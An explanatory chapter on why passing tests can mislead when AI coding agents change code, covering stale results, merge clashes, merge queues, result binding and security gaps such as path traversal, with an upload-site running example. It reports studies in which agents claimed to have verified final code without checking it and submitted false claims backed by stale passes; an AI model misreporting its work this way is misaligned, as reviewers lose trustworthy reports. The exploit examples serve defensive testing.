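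A reviewer can also learn from the tests how the agent interpreted the request. The site's owner might not see anything wrong with `UPLOAD_DIR + "/" + name`. But if the agent explains that its tests put a file called report.pdf in the uploads folder, the owner can reply that the site doesn't store files that way. An agent can make this easier by listing its test cases and its assumptions about the rest of the system in plain language, so the owner can check them before anyone runs the tests.

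## Why a result holds for one workspace state

The fifth premise is that the code people will use is in the same state as when the tests ran. The workspace state is everything that can affect a test result at a given moment, and it can change seconds after a run ends. Once it changes, the result is stale. The result is still a true record of what happened, but it describes code or an environment that no longer exists.

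### What a result depends on

One can write a test result as a function of three things:

```
result = run(code, tests, environment)
```

If all three stay the same, the result does too, except for flaky tests, which usually depend on some part of the environment that nobody controls. If any of the three changes, the only way to be sure of the new result is to run the tests again.

Most projects store their code with Git, a program that keeps the edit history as a series of saved versions called commits. Git computes an identifier for each commit from the saved files and their history, so changing a single character in a saved file produces a different identifier. People often use this identifier to name the version they tested, but it covers much less than the workspace state:

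| Part of the state | How it can change a result | Does the commit identifier cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Committed code and tests | Someone types 150 instead of 100 in `upload_fee` | Yes |
| Uncommitted files | The agent puts a helper function in a new file and forgets to commit it, so the tests pass only in its own workspace | No |
| Ignored files | A private configuration file changes how the test tool works | No |
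| Dependency versions | Version 10 of Pillow, a Python imaging library, removed a constant that many programs used for making thumbnails | Only if the project commits a list of exact versions |
| Settings | The uploads folder has a different location on the server | Usually not |
| Database contents | Every test user has an email address, but some real users don't | No |
| Clock | A test uses a link that expires on 1 January 2027, and fails from that day on | No |
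| Network | A test contacts another company's service, which changes the format of its answers | No |
| Hardware and operating system | A Mac normally treats Report.pdf and report.pdf as the same file, and a Linux server normally doesn't | No |

People tell Git to ignore temporary files and files that hold passwords or personal settings, so these are easy to overlook. Suppose the upload site's shared configuration file, `pyproject.toml`, makes pytest treat every warning as a failure. While debugging, a developer created an empty `pytest.ini`, a name on the project's ignore list. Pytest uses only one configuration file, and `pytest.ini` takes precedence over `pyproject.toml` even when it is empty, so warnings no longer fail tests on that machine.

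If an agent working there writes code that triggers a warning, its tests pass, but the same tests fail in a fresh copy of the commit on another machine. Git reports the same commit identifier and no uncommitted changes on both machines.

Generated files cause a similar problem. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes four runs in which the model MiniMax repaired a parser, the part of a program that reads structured text. In all four, the model edited the parser's grammar, regenerated the files built from it, and passed local checks. In the runs that failed, it then removed generated files as cleanup, so the files it submitted differed from the repair it had tested.

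### Edits after the last run

The simplest cause of a stale test result is another edit to the code. After the tests pass, the agent may rename a variable or delete a debugging line, edits that seem too small to need another run.

Agents often keep working after they have a correct patch. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked agents' patches during their runs, counting a patch as correct if it met the benchmark's standard. After the first correct patch, the agents spent about half to two-thirds of their remaining steps on verification. In all but one setting, only 2–6% of these steps were further edits to the source code. Even so, 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with an incorrect one. In those runs, the agent may well have seen tests genuinely pass on code that it later replaced.

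*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined agents' claims that they had verified their final code. It counted a claim as supported only if the agent had run a relevant check on the delivered files after its last source edit. Unsupported claims appeared in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) in one arm of the experiment and 32 of 510 (about 6%) in the other. Some of those agents may never have run a relevant check, so these figures may include more than stale results. The AI assistant that reviewed the records could see the overall results, which also makes the exact rates uncertain.

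Checking again after the last edit is associated with success. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), agents repair programs they can also operate through a graphical interface. On web tasks, agents that rechecked the behaviour through the interface after their final edit succeeded 45.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those that didn't. The difference was similarly large for mobile apps but small for games (16.6% against 12.8%). These comparisons cover only 116 attempts and don't show that rechecking caused the success, since an agent that is stuck may run out of time before it has anything worth rechecking.

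When several agents share a codebase, one agent's edit can make another's result stale. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports a case in which one agent called another's module with an argument the module didn't accept, which made 34 tests fail until a third agent fixed the module 80 minutes later. The study also counted 197 tests that stopped passing after edits to shared code, and 108 of them never passed again. The main agent had rechecked nearly every such edit, but mostly with inputs it had stored earlier.

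### Two changes that pass alone and fail together

A test result can also become outdated even if the agent's own code hasn't changed. An agent usually works on a separate branch, which starts as a copy of the main branch, the shared version of the project. By the time the agent's change is merged into the main branch, other people and agents may have merged work that its test run didn't include.

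Suppose the upload site has a function that looks up who owns a file:

```python
def find_owner(name):
    return OWNERS[name]
```

If no file has that name, Python raises a `KeyError`. The error has been crashing one of the site's pages, so the site's owner asks an agent to make the function return `None` instead. The agent changes the second line to `return OWNERS.get(name)`, updates all existing code that relied on the error, and adds a test that `find_owner("new.txt")` returns `None`. All the tests pass.

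Meanwhile, a second agent has started from the same old version. Its task is to add a check for whether a file name is still free, and it puts this code in other files:

```python
def name_is_free(name):
    try:
        find_owner(name)
    except KeyError:
        return True
    return False

def test_new_name():
    assert name_is_free("new.txt")
```

The function looks up the owner and treats the name as free if the lookup returns an error. All the tests pass here too.

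| Version of the code | `find_owner("new.txt")` | `name_is_free("new.txt")` | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change alone | Returns `None` | Does not exist yet | All pass |
| Second change alone | Raises `KeyError` | `True` | All pass |
| Both changes | Returns `None` | `False` | `test_new_name` fails |

Git merges the two changes without a warning because they edit different files. In the merged program, the lookup never raises the error, so `name_is_free` returns `False` for every name and the site refuses all new files. Each agent was right about the code it had. The first couldn't update a function that didn't exist yet, and the second relied on what the lookup did at the time.

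Running the tests on the merged code reveals the clash only because the second agent tested a free name. If it had tested only a name already in use, every test would have passed on the merged code too.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a textual conflict, two changes edit the same lines, or one deletes a file that the other edits, and Git stops the merge. In a build conflict, Git merges the text but the result doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the merged program compiles but behaves wrongly, as the upload site does.

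According to *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025), two earlier studies found that most build conflicts arise when one branch removes or changes a declaration that the other branch refers to, which is similar to what happens in the example. A compiler normally catches these conflicts, but `find_owner` would compile without an error because it keeps its name and argument.

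Even two deletions can clash. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example based on a real merge in jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages. The code twice called a method that tidies up spaces, when one call would have been enough. Two developers each removed a different call, so the merged version had none.

### How often merged changes clash

If each change merged since the test run has a 1% chance of clashing with the agent's change, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one clash after *n* merges is:

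```
P(at least one clash) = 1 - 0.99^n
```

The chance that at least one later merge is incompatible with the change is about 10% after 10 merges and about 39% after 50. In the first Bayes example, a pass gave an 83% probability that a change was correct. If that pass is 50 merges old, the probability that the change is correct and still works with everything merged since is only about 50%.

The 1% is an assumption, and real rates depend on how closely the changes are related. The best measurements come from Uber, where thousands of engineers share very large repositories. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) measured conflicts between changes to the company's Android and iOS apps. It counted a real conflict when a change worked on its own and the earlier changes worked without it, but all of them together broke the main branch.

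At Uber, the chance of a real conflict was 5% with two pending changes that touched the same logical part of the code, and 40% with 16. If the newest change had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with each of the other 15, the figure would be 54%, so real conflicts were somewhat more concentrated than independence implies. Uber also found that a change based on a version of the main branch one to ten hours old had a 10–20% chance of breaking that branch.

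Uber merged hundreds of changes within minutes before launching a new version of its rider app. Each change had passed its tests, but together they made the app substantially slower, and engineers spent several hours searching for the changes responsible while new ones kept arriving.

Agents are likely to make such situations more common because they produce many changes at once. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request to the same project. They then tried merging one pair from each of several hundred projects. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs by the same agent and 41.7% of pairs by different agents.

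The difference between those two figures may not be due to the agents. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), the same researchers compared the two kinds of pairs within 60 projects that had both. In those projects, the rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the researchers no longer claim that mixing agents makes conflicts more likely.

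In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried merging 107,026 agent pull requests into their projects' main code and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. They excluded pull requests the projects had already merged, which probably raises the rate. The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% at around two changed lines to nearly 30% at around 25.

Textual conflicts show how much agents' work overlaps, but they are the least dangerous kind because Git can't complete the merge until someone resolves them. Conflicts that merge cleanly are the ones that leave misleading test passes, and there is little evidence on how often agents cause them.

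Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked for patches that pass a test separately but fail it when combined. They took 417 pairs of related Django pull requests that merged cleanly and had agents solve the two tasks in each pair separately, from the same starting version. They then ran the same tests on each patch alone and on the two combined. In 834 runs, only one combined pair failed a test that both patches had passed alone.

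The first comparison found many more apparent clashes, but most were errors in the comparison itself. It ran only its own task's tests on each separate patch but both tasks' tests on the combination, so a patch that broke the other task's test by itself looked like a clash with the other patch.

One clash in 834 probably understates the risk. The tasks came from work that projects had already reviewed and merged, and people may have made those changes compatible along the way. Xia and colleagues also wrote their own changes, which renamed a function, added a required argument or altered what the function returned. They had GPT-5.5 write code that used the function, without telling it about the change, and 105 of 108 runs failed after merging. They built these tasks to cause clashes, so the 97% failure rate isn't an estimate for everyday work either.

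### When production differs from the test machine

Production is the environment where people use the program. Moving the code there replaces the third part of the function, its environment, even if nobody edits or merges anything after the last test run.

If the owner tests `get_upload` on a Mac, a request for Report.pdf finds the file report.pdf. On a Linux server, the same request normally returns `None`. The test program may also have permission to read every file in its folder, while the website's account on the server does not. In that case, `get_upload` finds the file on the server but fails to open it. Testing with two files in the folder also can't show how `get_upload` behaves when there are two million.

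Teams reduce these differences by building the program once and installing the same build they tested in production, so that nobody recompiles it with newer dependencies. Many also keep a staging environment, a copy of production that real users never see. It costs money to run and is rarely exact, because real data is often private and real traffic is hard to imitate. After installation, a few quick checks on the live program can confirm that it starts, reads its database and answers requests.

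Those checks have to run on the right version. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at MewDesign, a company that makes an AI design product, the system that installs new versions once accepted a request before the running program had changed. A test of the live site at that point would have run on the old version and passed. The company now requires evidence of which version is running and whether it works.

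### Binding a result to a version

To prevent people from using stale results, a harness can attach each result to the state that produced it. It does this with a content hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing any of the data almost certainly changes the hash. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the run, the harness computes a hash of every file that could affect the result, including tests, uncommitted files and ignored files.
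2. It adds the exact dependency versions, the settings and an identifier for the environment.
3. After the run, it computes the hash again, in case a test or another agent edited something meanwhile, and stores the hash with the command and the result.
4. Before anyone relies on the result, it computes the hash of the current state and compares the two. If they differ, the result is stale.

Computing a hash is quick, but deciding what to include in it is harder. Tests often create logs and temporary files, which would make every result stale immediately, so somebody has to exclude them. Excluding all ignored files would be simple, but it would also exclude the `pytest.ini` that switched off the warnings. The clock and other companies' services can't go into the hash, although the harness can fix the date during tests and replace a service with recorded answers.

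The comparison in the last step matters as much as the record. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) tested a system in which agents support their claims with signed records they cannot forge. The system accepted only 10 of 712 false claims, and all ten cited a genuine pass from before the code changed.

Pang and colleagues describe a workflow at MewDesign in which a change can take each step towards release only if its human approval, review, test results and other required evidence all refer to the current version. Under their rule, evidence for one version cannot prove a claim about another, even if both belong to the same pull request.

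The rule had an effect in one reported case. At 14:16, the workflow recorded that a change was running properly in the test environment. At 14:59, a review led to a new version, and the workflow cancelled the earlier approval and evidence. At 15:56, an automated reviewer inspected the new version and found that its required checks had run against an earlier state of the code it would merge into. The checks had passed, but the reviewer stopped the change instead of reusing their results.

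If the new version differed only slightly, the old results may still have been good evidence, and a person who read the difference might reasonably have accepted them. A program can check whether two versions are identical, but deciding whether they are close enough takes the kind of judgement that the tests were meant to replace. In the upload example, the first agent's change to `find_owner` was a single line.

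The evidence for the workflow is slight. Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from 26 issues and pull requests, all created within about two days in July 2026. Five pull requests reached the stage where the workflow locks a test to an exact version. Three went on to the test environment and two stopped before merging. The researchers all work for the company, and they had no comparison group. The case shows that the rule can stop a stale result, but not how often it would miss one. The researchers acknowledge that the state can still change between a check and the next action.

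Strict binding can also prevent useful work. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rejects any report whose code, task or version doesn't match the current one. Given 30 minutes for each SWE-bench Lite task, it solved 7 of 19, while an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. None of the 19 runs reached the system's final confirmation. The researchers shortened the study after seeing interim results and call it exploratory. The system also added separate planning, reporting and review steps, so the matching requirement may explain little of the lower score.

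### Clean builds and reruns

In a clean build, a server creates an empty, isolated environment, copies in the committed files, installs the dependencies and runs the tests. If the agent left a needed helper file out of the commit, the tests fail. The clean build also excludes any ignored `pytest.ini` that affected the agent's run.

The server should install dependencies from a lock file, a committed list of every dependency and its exact version, because otherwise two clean builds a week apart may use different library versions. But a lock file also keeps out security fixes until someone updates it, and each update requires a new test run.

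Clean builds take time, often much more than the tests if the project is slow to install. They also don't help with merges, since the commit they start from may be hours behind the main branch. The remedy is to rebase, which reapplies the change to the latest main branch, and then rerun the tests. In the upload example, the second agent would rebase onto a version with the new `find_owner`, rerun its tests and see `test_new_name` fail.

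A test can fail after rebasing even when the program is correct. If the second agent had also written a test that `find_owner` raises `KeyError` for an unknown name, that test would now fail, although the function does what the site's owner asked for. Somebody then has to decide whether to correct the test or the code.

GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, can require every branch to be up to date before it merges. This closes the gap, but each merge puts all the other waiting branches out of date. If ten changes are ready and those still waiting rerun their tests after every merge, they need 45 reruns on top of the original ten runs.

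### Merge queues

A merge queue automates this. People add a change to the queue instead of merging it directly, and the queue tests it together with the changes ahead of it.

The simplest version handles one change at a time, which is too slow for a large company. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last change would wait more than 20 days. One could test changes in batches, but a single bad change then fails the whole batch, and larger batches fail more often. Another approach is to start testing each change immediately, assuming that all the earlier ones will pass. If one of them fails, the system has to abandon every run that included it and start again.

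Uber's SubmitQueue runs tests for several possible outcomes at the same time. If changes 1 and 2 are waiting, it can test change 1 alone, both changes together, and change 2 alone. If change 1 passes, the system uses the combined result to decide whether change 2 can follow. If change 1 fails, it uses the result for change 2 alone. Either way, there is no wait for a new run.

Covering every outcome takes 2^*n* − 1 runs for *n* changes, which is 7 for three changes and 1,023 for ten. SubmitQueue therefore uses a statistical model to predict which changes will pass and runs the most likely combinations first. It also identifies changes that can't affect each other and tests them separately.

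GitHub now offers a simpler queue. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, it works like this for two changes:

1. When someone adds change 1, the queue creates a temporary branch with the latest main branch and change 1, and runs the required tests on it.
2. When someone adds change 2, the queue creates another temporary branch with the main branch, change 1 and change 2, and tests that.
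3. If both runs pass, the queue merges the second temporary branch, which contains both changes.
4. If the run for change 1 fails, the queue removes it and tests change 2 again without it.

With the upload site's two changes, the first run would pass and the second would fail on `test_new_name`. The queue would then merge the new `find_owner` and send `name_is_free` back to its author.

The merge queue's temporary branches have different commit identifiers from the pull requests, so passing tests on the pull request and passing tests in the queue are results for different code. A project also has to set up its tests to run on the temporary branches. Otherwise, the queue waits for results that never arrive, and the merge fails.

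One queue setting lets a project merge a change that failed its tests, as long as the last change in its group passed. GitHub suggests this setting for tests that fail intermittently. With it on, the queue establishes only that the group's final version passed. Undoing the last change may therefore return the project to an earlier version that failed.

The main drawbacks are waiting and computer time. *CI at Scale* (2025), a later account of SubmitQueue, lists longer waits as a limitation: the system handles changes in the order people submit them, so one change with slow tests can hold up many quick ones. In *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue*, Uber argues that a quick change can safely go ahead of a slow one if the system has tested every possible order of outcomes. For a project with a few merges a day, rerunning the tests by hand after rebasing may be enough.

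### Reusing results safely

A build tool can often avoid rerunning a test after an edit. It can record which files the test depends on, directly or through other code, and reuse the old result if none of them has changed since the test last passed.

In the upload example, `test_new_name` depends on two files, one containing `name_is_free` and the other containing `find_owner`. When the first agent's change arrives, the tool detects that the `find_owner` file has changed and reruns the test. The tests for `upload_fee` depend on neither file, so their old results remain valid. This is consistent with the rule that a result holds for only one state, because nothing those tests depend on has changed.

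However, each test's list of dependencies must be complete. A test may open a settings file whose name the program computes at run time, or read a table in a database. If that file or table isn't listed, changing it won't trigger a rerun, and the tool will report an old pass as current. Running each test in an environment that contains only its listed files helps, because a test with an unlisted dependency then fails visibly. Keeping the lists accurate takes ongoing work.

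Comparing which files two changes edit is not an adequate shortcut. The upload site's two changes edit no files in common. The comparison does not reliably predict even textual conflicts. Subramanian and colleagues examined 167 pairs of agent pull requests with such conflicts, and in 79 of them (47.3%) the two pull requests edited entirely different files. This can happen when one branch started from a later version of the project and so already contains other people's edits to a file that the other pull request changes.

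They recommend trying every merge, since Git can do that in a median of 0.02 seconds. They also stress that a clean merge shows only that the text fits together, not that the program compiles or works.

### What a valid binding proves

Suppose the upload site has a server test the committed code for `get_upload` in a clean environment, record a hash of everything involved, and confirm before release that the hash still matches. The record then proves that the three tests passed on the exact code about to go live.

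The function still returns `None` for every real request, because the tests share the agent's mistake about how the site stores its files. The hash would be just as valid if the tests had no assertions. It depends on the contents of the test files, but not on whether their expected values are right or whether they omit an important case. Zhao, Liu and colleagues say that LoopSkill can likewise prove that a report concerns a particular patch, but not that the patch fixes the issue.

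Binding therefore doesn't lower the rate at which tests accept wrong changes, but it helps once somebody discovers a bad test. If the site's owner learns that the download tests rest on a false assumption, the owner can use the records to find which released versions depended on those tests and run a corrected test on each.

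## Safety: what passing tests leave open about harm

The sixth premise is that what the person wanted includes what safety requires. People who request a new feature rarely mention what the program must never do.

Functional correctness concerns whether a program works when used as intended. For example, a request for report.pdf should return report.pdf. Security concerns harm that someone causes on purpose, such as by reading another customer's files. Safety covers both that and harm that nobody intends, such as lost data, an outage or a patient getting the wrong dose. A clean-up program that deletes every file older than a year, as its owner asked, may be correct and secure but still destroy the only copy of a contract.

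### Claims that nothing bad ever happens

To call a change safe is to claim that nothing unacceptable will happen in any situation the program can meet:

```
for every situation x: running the program in x causes no unacceptable harm
```

A program is safe only if it causes no harm in any situation, so one failing test can show that it is unsafe. A passing test rules out only one possible counterexample. A finite set of passing tests can establish safety only if it covers every situation, or if something else, such as a formal proof, connects the tested situations to the rest.

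Functional correctness is also a claim about many inputs, but a program that fails on a few of them can still be useful. Someone who requests report.pdf and receives it has what they wanted, even if other requests fail. For security, a failure on a single input can be enough to cause serious harm. If one file name returns the site's passwords, an attacker can use it to steal them, even if a million other names are harmless.

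Ordinary tests also check that the code produces the intended result, but they seldom check that it does nothing else. A version of `get_upload` that returned the right file and also emailed a copy to a stranger would pass all three download tests.

### A file name that leaves the uploads folder

Suppose the site keeps its uploads in /srv/site/uploads and its settings, including the database password, in /srv/site/settings.py. In a file path, two dots mean the folder above. If a visitor asks for `../settings.py`, `get_upload` builds this location:

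```
/srv/site/uploads/../settings.py
```

The operating system resolves that to /srv/site/settings.py, which exists, so the function returns its contents. This works as long as the download page passes the name on unchanged and the website's account can read the file, which it normally can because the site needs its settings.

Programmers call this path traversal. The three tests still pass, and their coverage is 100% by every measure, including path coverage, because the function has only two execution paths and the tests take both. The attack runs the same lines as the request for report.pdf. It even works on the version of the site that saves uploads under numbers, where `get_upload` can't find any real upload by name.

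*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same fault in a system where several agents split the work. The planning agent asked for code to read a file and format the response, but didn't mention keeping the path inside a safe folder. The coding agent joined the user's input to the folder's location. The reviewing agent checked that the code did everything it was supposed to do, and approved it.

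The repair is easy to get wrong too. Suppose an agent adds this check:

```python
path = os.path.realpath(UPLOAD_DIR + "/" + name)
if not path.startswith(UPLOAD_DIR):
    return None
```

The first line resolves the path to its actual location, and the check refuses any location that doesn't start with `/srv/site/uploads`. A request for `../settings.py` now returns `None`. But if the server has a folder called `/srv/site/uploads-old`, its location starts with the same characters, so a request for `../uploads-old/salaries.pdf` still succeeds. Bai and colleagues found an agent that made this kind of mistake, comparing text where it should have compared folders. Here, adding a slash to the end of `/srv/site/uploads` in the check would fix it.

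### Ordinary use and attack as sources of inputs

If visitors requested random 14-character names made up of letters, digits, full stops and slashes, `../settings.py` would be one of 64^14 possible names, or about 1.9 × 10^25. At a billion requests a second, it would come up about once in 600 million years. Real visitors are even less likely to request it, because they ask for files they know about.

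A failure rate estimated from visitors' requests with the rule of three doesn't apply to an attacker, because an attacker chooses the input. Settings files tend to have standard names in standard places, so an attacker might need only a few guesses to find one. Someone can also deliberately write code that passes its tests and misbehaves only under rare conditions. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* describes vulnerable patches, some deliberate and some accidental, that passed every test.

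### How often working code is insecure

Several benchmarks measure how often agents write code that works but is insecure. Each task is based on a real vulnerability. The agent receives a request to write the affected feature, with no description of the danger, and separate tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure.

The largest of them, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), has 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Each of its 150 vulnerabilities is used for three tasks: filling in missing functions, rewriting missing files and rebuilding a larger part of the program. The security tests attack the running program and check whether the attack succeeds. Six recent models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, producing code that both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1% of tasks, and the other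 five did so on 16.4% to 24.7%.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to write the part of a Java program that imports archives containing YAML, a text format for structured data. The library it used has a default mode, which lets a YAML file specify which Java classes the program creates, and a safe mode, which doesn't. Kimi K3 chose the default. It wrote 27 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and ended with 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. More checks of ordinary archives would not have revealed the security problem, because both modes read those archives correctly.

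*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 186 feature requests from Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting the code with little review. The security tests came from the developers' fixes, and the researchers rewrote any tests that depended on how a fix worked. The average task had 67 functional tests and between three and four security tests.

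One of these tasks concerned Django's password check. The secure version does a slow calculation even for accounts with no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. For these accounts, Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned the right answer immediately, faster than for a username that doesn't exist. An attacker who timed the responses could find out which usernames were real. The functional tests missed this because they didn't check how long the answer took.

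*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 105 tasks in C and C++, languages in which a mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Each agent received a requirement and the version of the project from just before a human developer made such a mistake while implementing that requirement. An exploit program checked for the original vulnerability, and a static analyser, which examines code without running it, looked for new ones.

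The table gives results for one leading setup on each benchmark, plus a run of Wu and colleagues' tasks with a security reminder. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model and tasks | Works | Works and passes the security checks | Working code that fails them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Python features | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, C and C++ | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% |
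| GPT-5.6 Sol, seven languages | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same tasks with a reminder | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

These figures don't estimate how often everyday changes are insecure. Each task comes from a place where somebody had already written vulnerable code, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases. Many ordinary changes, such as correcting a label on a page, offer much less opportunity for a security mistake. But passing the security checks shows only that the code resisted the attacks in those checks, so some of the code in the third column may have other vulnerabilities.

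The reminder was a single sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. It nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working, secure code, which suggests that the model could often avoid the fault but didn't do so unless asked. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate by only 1.1 points. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a general security reminder from the start, and also telling Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its rate only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

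In an older study, Bai and colleagues ran seven agent systems on 150 security-related tasks, all with GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable runs. They looked for code that passed the available functional checks but that a static analyser or a scoring formula marked as risky. They found 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170 as insecure.

That is 16.5% of the runs, but it isn't a general failure rate. The researchers chose later tasks to find more examples of particular faults, and they reviewed only the code that automatic checks had flagged, so they would have missed any other vulnerabilities. The study is more useful for showing how the faults arose. The agent left out a needed protection in 82 cases, added one that didn't fully work in 36, and introduced a new vulnerability in 52.

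### Local checks and unstated policies

Wu and colleagues found that the share of attempts that both worked and were secure varied widely by type of weakness. Across the six models, it was 34.3% for memory safety, 24.3% for path and file handling, 18.3% for access control, and 0.7% (one attempt in 144) for tasks where the program had to withhold certain information.

They attribute this to what each kind of protection requires a programmer to know. A careful programmer checks that a position is inside a table before reading from it, whatever the program is for. But the code alone doesn't show which customer should see which file. That depends on the site's policy, which the task descriptions never stated. The reminder to write secure code hardly helped with these tasks.

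`get_upload` has both problems. An agent could add a local check that keeps the path inside the uploads folder without asking anyone. Even with that check, the function returns any customer's file to anyone who knows its name. That is fine for a site that hosts public pictures but a serious breach for one that stores medical records. The function and its tests would be the same on both sites, so the owner has to say which policy applies.

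### What exploit tests add

An exploit test tries an attack and passes only if the attack fails. For the download function, the set-up step could put the same secret text in two files outside the uploads folder:

```python
def test_stays_inside():
    assert open("/srv/site/secret.txt", "rb").read() == SECRET
    for name in ["../secret.txt", "./../secret.txt",
                 "../uploads-old/secret.txt", "/srv/site/secret.txt"]:
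        assert get_upload(name) != SECRET
```

The first assertion is a positive control that confirms one of the secrets is there to steal. The original function fails on the first name, and the version with the faulty check fails on the third. The fourth name is harmless today because `get_upload` appends it to the folder's path. But Python's usual function for joining paths discards the folder when the name starts with a slash, so the test includes this name to guard against a later cleanup that uses that function and makes the name dangerous.

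The test checks only whether the secret comes back, so it accepts any repair that returns something else. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach. It describes a security requirement as an effect that must always hold, lists different ways to attack it, and tests for the effect of the attack. For example, a site can refuse an unauthorised visitor with an error or send them to another page, and a good test allows both. According to the paper, security tests written for a particular fix can miss other attacks or reject other valid repairs.

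Poor tests can also accept code that has no protection at all. Before building their benchmark, Wu and colleagues had five security experts examine tests from an existing collection. Many of these tests searched the program's text instead of attacking the program, and an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. The experts rewrote them, and the researchers confirmed that vulnerable code failed the new tests even when the fix was pasted in as a comment.

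In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how many incomplete repairs good exploit tests miss. They generated 353 programs with deliberate vulnerabilities and asked agents to find and repair them. They had GPT-5.6-Luna rate one patch for each program twice, on a scale from 0 to 100, and sent a patch to a security expert if the ratings differed by more than 20 points. The expert judged 29 of the 41 patches sent for review incomplete. Eight of those 29 were among the 100 patches that had passed all the tests, including the exploit tests.

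The true number may well be higher than eight, because no expert looked at the patches on which the two ratings agreed. Both ratings came from the same model, which could easily have missed the same gap twice.

Often there is no exploit to test a repair against. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which only 4.1% of 75,807 publicly listed vulnerabilities had a public exploit within a year. An agent can write its own exploit from a description of the fault, but if it misunderstands the fault, the exploit and the repair may share the mistake. A repair can also stop an exploit by breaking the code, since a function that always returns `None` is immune to path traversal. Tran and colleagues therefore count a repair as successful only if it also passes the project's ordinary tests, where the project has them.

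### Fuzzing, static analysis and expert review

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other signs of trouble. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further, so they gradually reach parts of the program that nobody thought to test. They are particularly good at finding memory errors, which a tool can detect without knowing what the program is for. Chen and colleagues' tasks all involve memory faults, drawn from collections that include faults reported by OSS-Fuzz, a project that fuzzes widely used open-source software.

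A fuzzer would soon call `get_upload` with an empty name. The function would then try to open the uploads folder as a file, and Python would raise an error. The fuzzer would probably not report `../settings.py`, because returning a file isn't a crash. Its search for inputs that run new code wouldn't lead it to that name either, because the attack runs the same lines as an ordinary download. If the fuzzer were combined with the secret files, it could report any name that returned the secret.

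Static analysis can cover code that no test runs. An analyser could follow a visitor's input from the download page to the line that opens a file, and warn that nothing restricts it in between. But static analysis also raises false alarms. Chen and colleagues checked 120 flagged programs by hand and found that 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions and 49.6% were not vulnerable. In Bai and colleagues' study, about a third of the flagged candidates were harmless.

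A static analyser also detects only the patterns its makers gave it. It may flag as dangerous code that opens a file whose name comes from a visitor, but it can't determine that salaries.pdf is confidential.

An expert can ask what an attacker would want from the site and whether the code would let them get it. But experts are slow and expensive, and each knows some kinds of attack better than others. AI reviewers are cheaper, but they rarely caught the vulnerability in Bai and colleagues' confirmed cases. However, those reviewers ran on an old model, the same one used by the agents that had written the code.

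Reviewers based on different models may do better. At least one of the six models in Wu and colleagues' benchmark wrote secure, working code for 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. A second model might therefore notice some of what the first one missed, but all six failed on the other 56% of tasks. The study also tested how well models write code, not how well they review it.

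### Harms that unit tests seldom reach

A unit test usually runs one function at a time, on a small amount of data, in a disposable environment. Some harm arises only when those conditions change.

**Concurrency.** Suppose two people upload different files called plan.pdf at the same moment. The site calls `name_is_free` for each and gets `True` both times, because neither file has been saved yet. It then saves both, so one overwrites the other. Both answers were correct when the function returned them, but the first save made the other answer out of date. The gap between check and save may last only a few thousandths of a second, so a test that uploads one file after another will never hit it, but a busy site eventually will. The safe design is to have the database reserve the name in a single step, so that the second request fails.

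`get_upload` reads the whole file into memory before sending it. This makes no difference with the small files in the tests, but if 40 people download a 1,000 MB video at once, the site needs about 40 GB of memory and may crash for everyone. A load test, which imitates many users at once, would reveal this. The function could avoid the problem by reading and sending the file in small pieces.

**Irreversible data changes.** A data migration is a program that converts stored data to a new form. Suppose the owner wants searches to ignore capital letters, and an agent writes a migration that renames every file in lower case. If one customer has uploaded Report.pdf and another report.pdf, both end up with the same name and one file is lost. The test folder contains only report.pdf and photo.jpg, so every test passes. Before running the migration, the team should back up the data and check that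 the backup can be restored. Running the migration on a copy of the real data and counting the files before and after would expose the loss.

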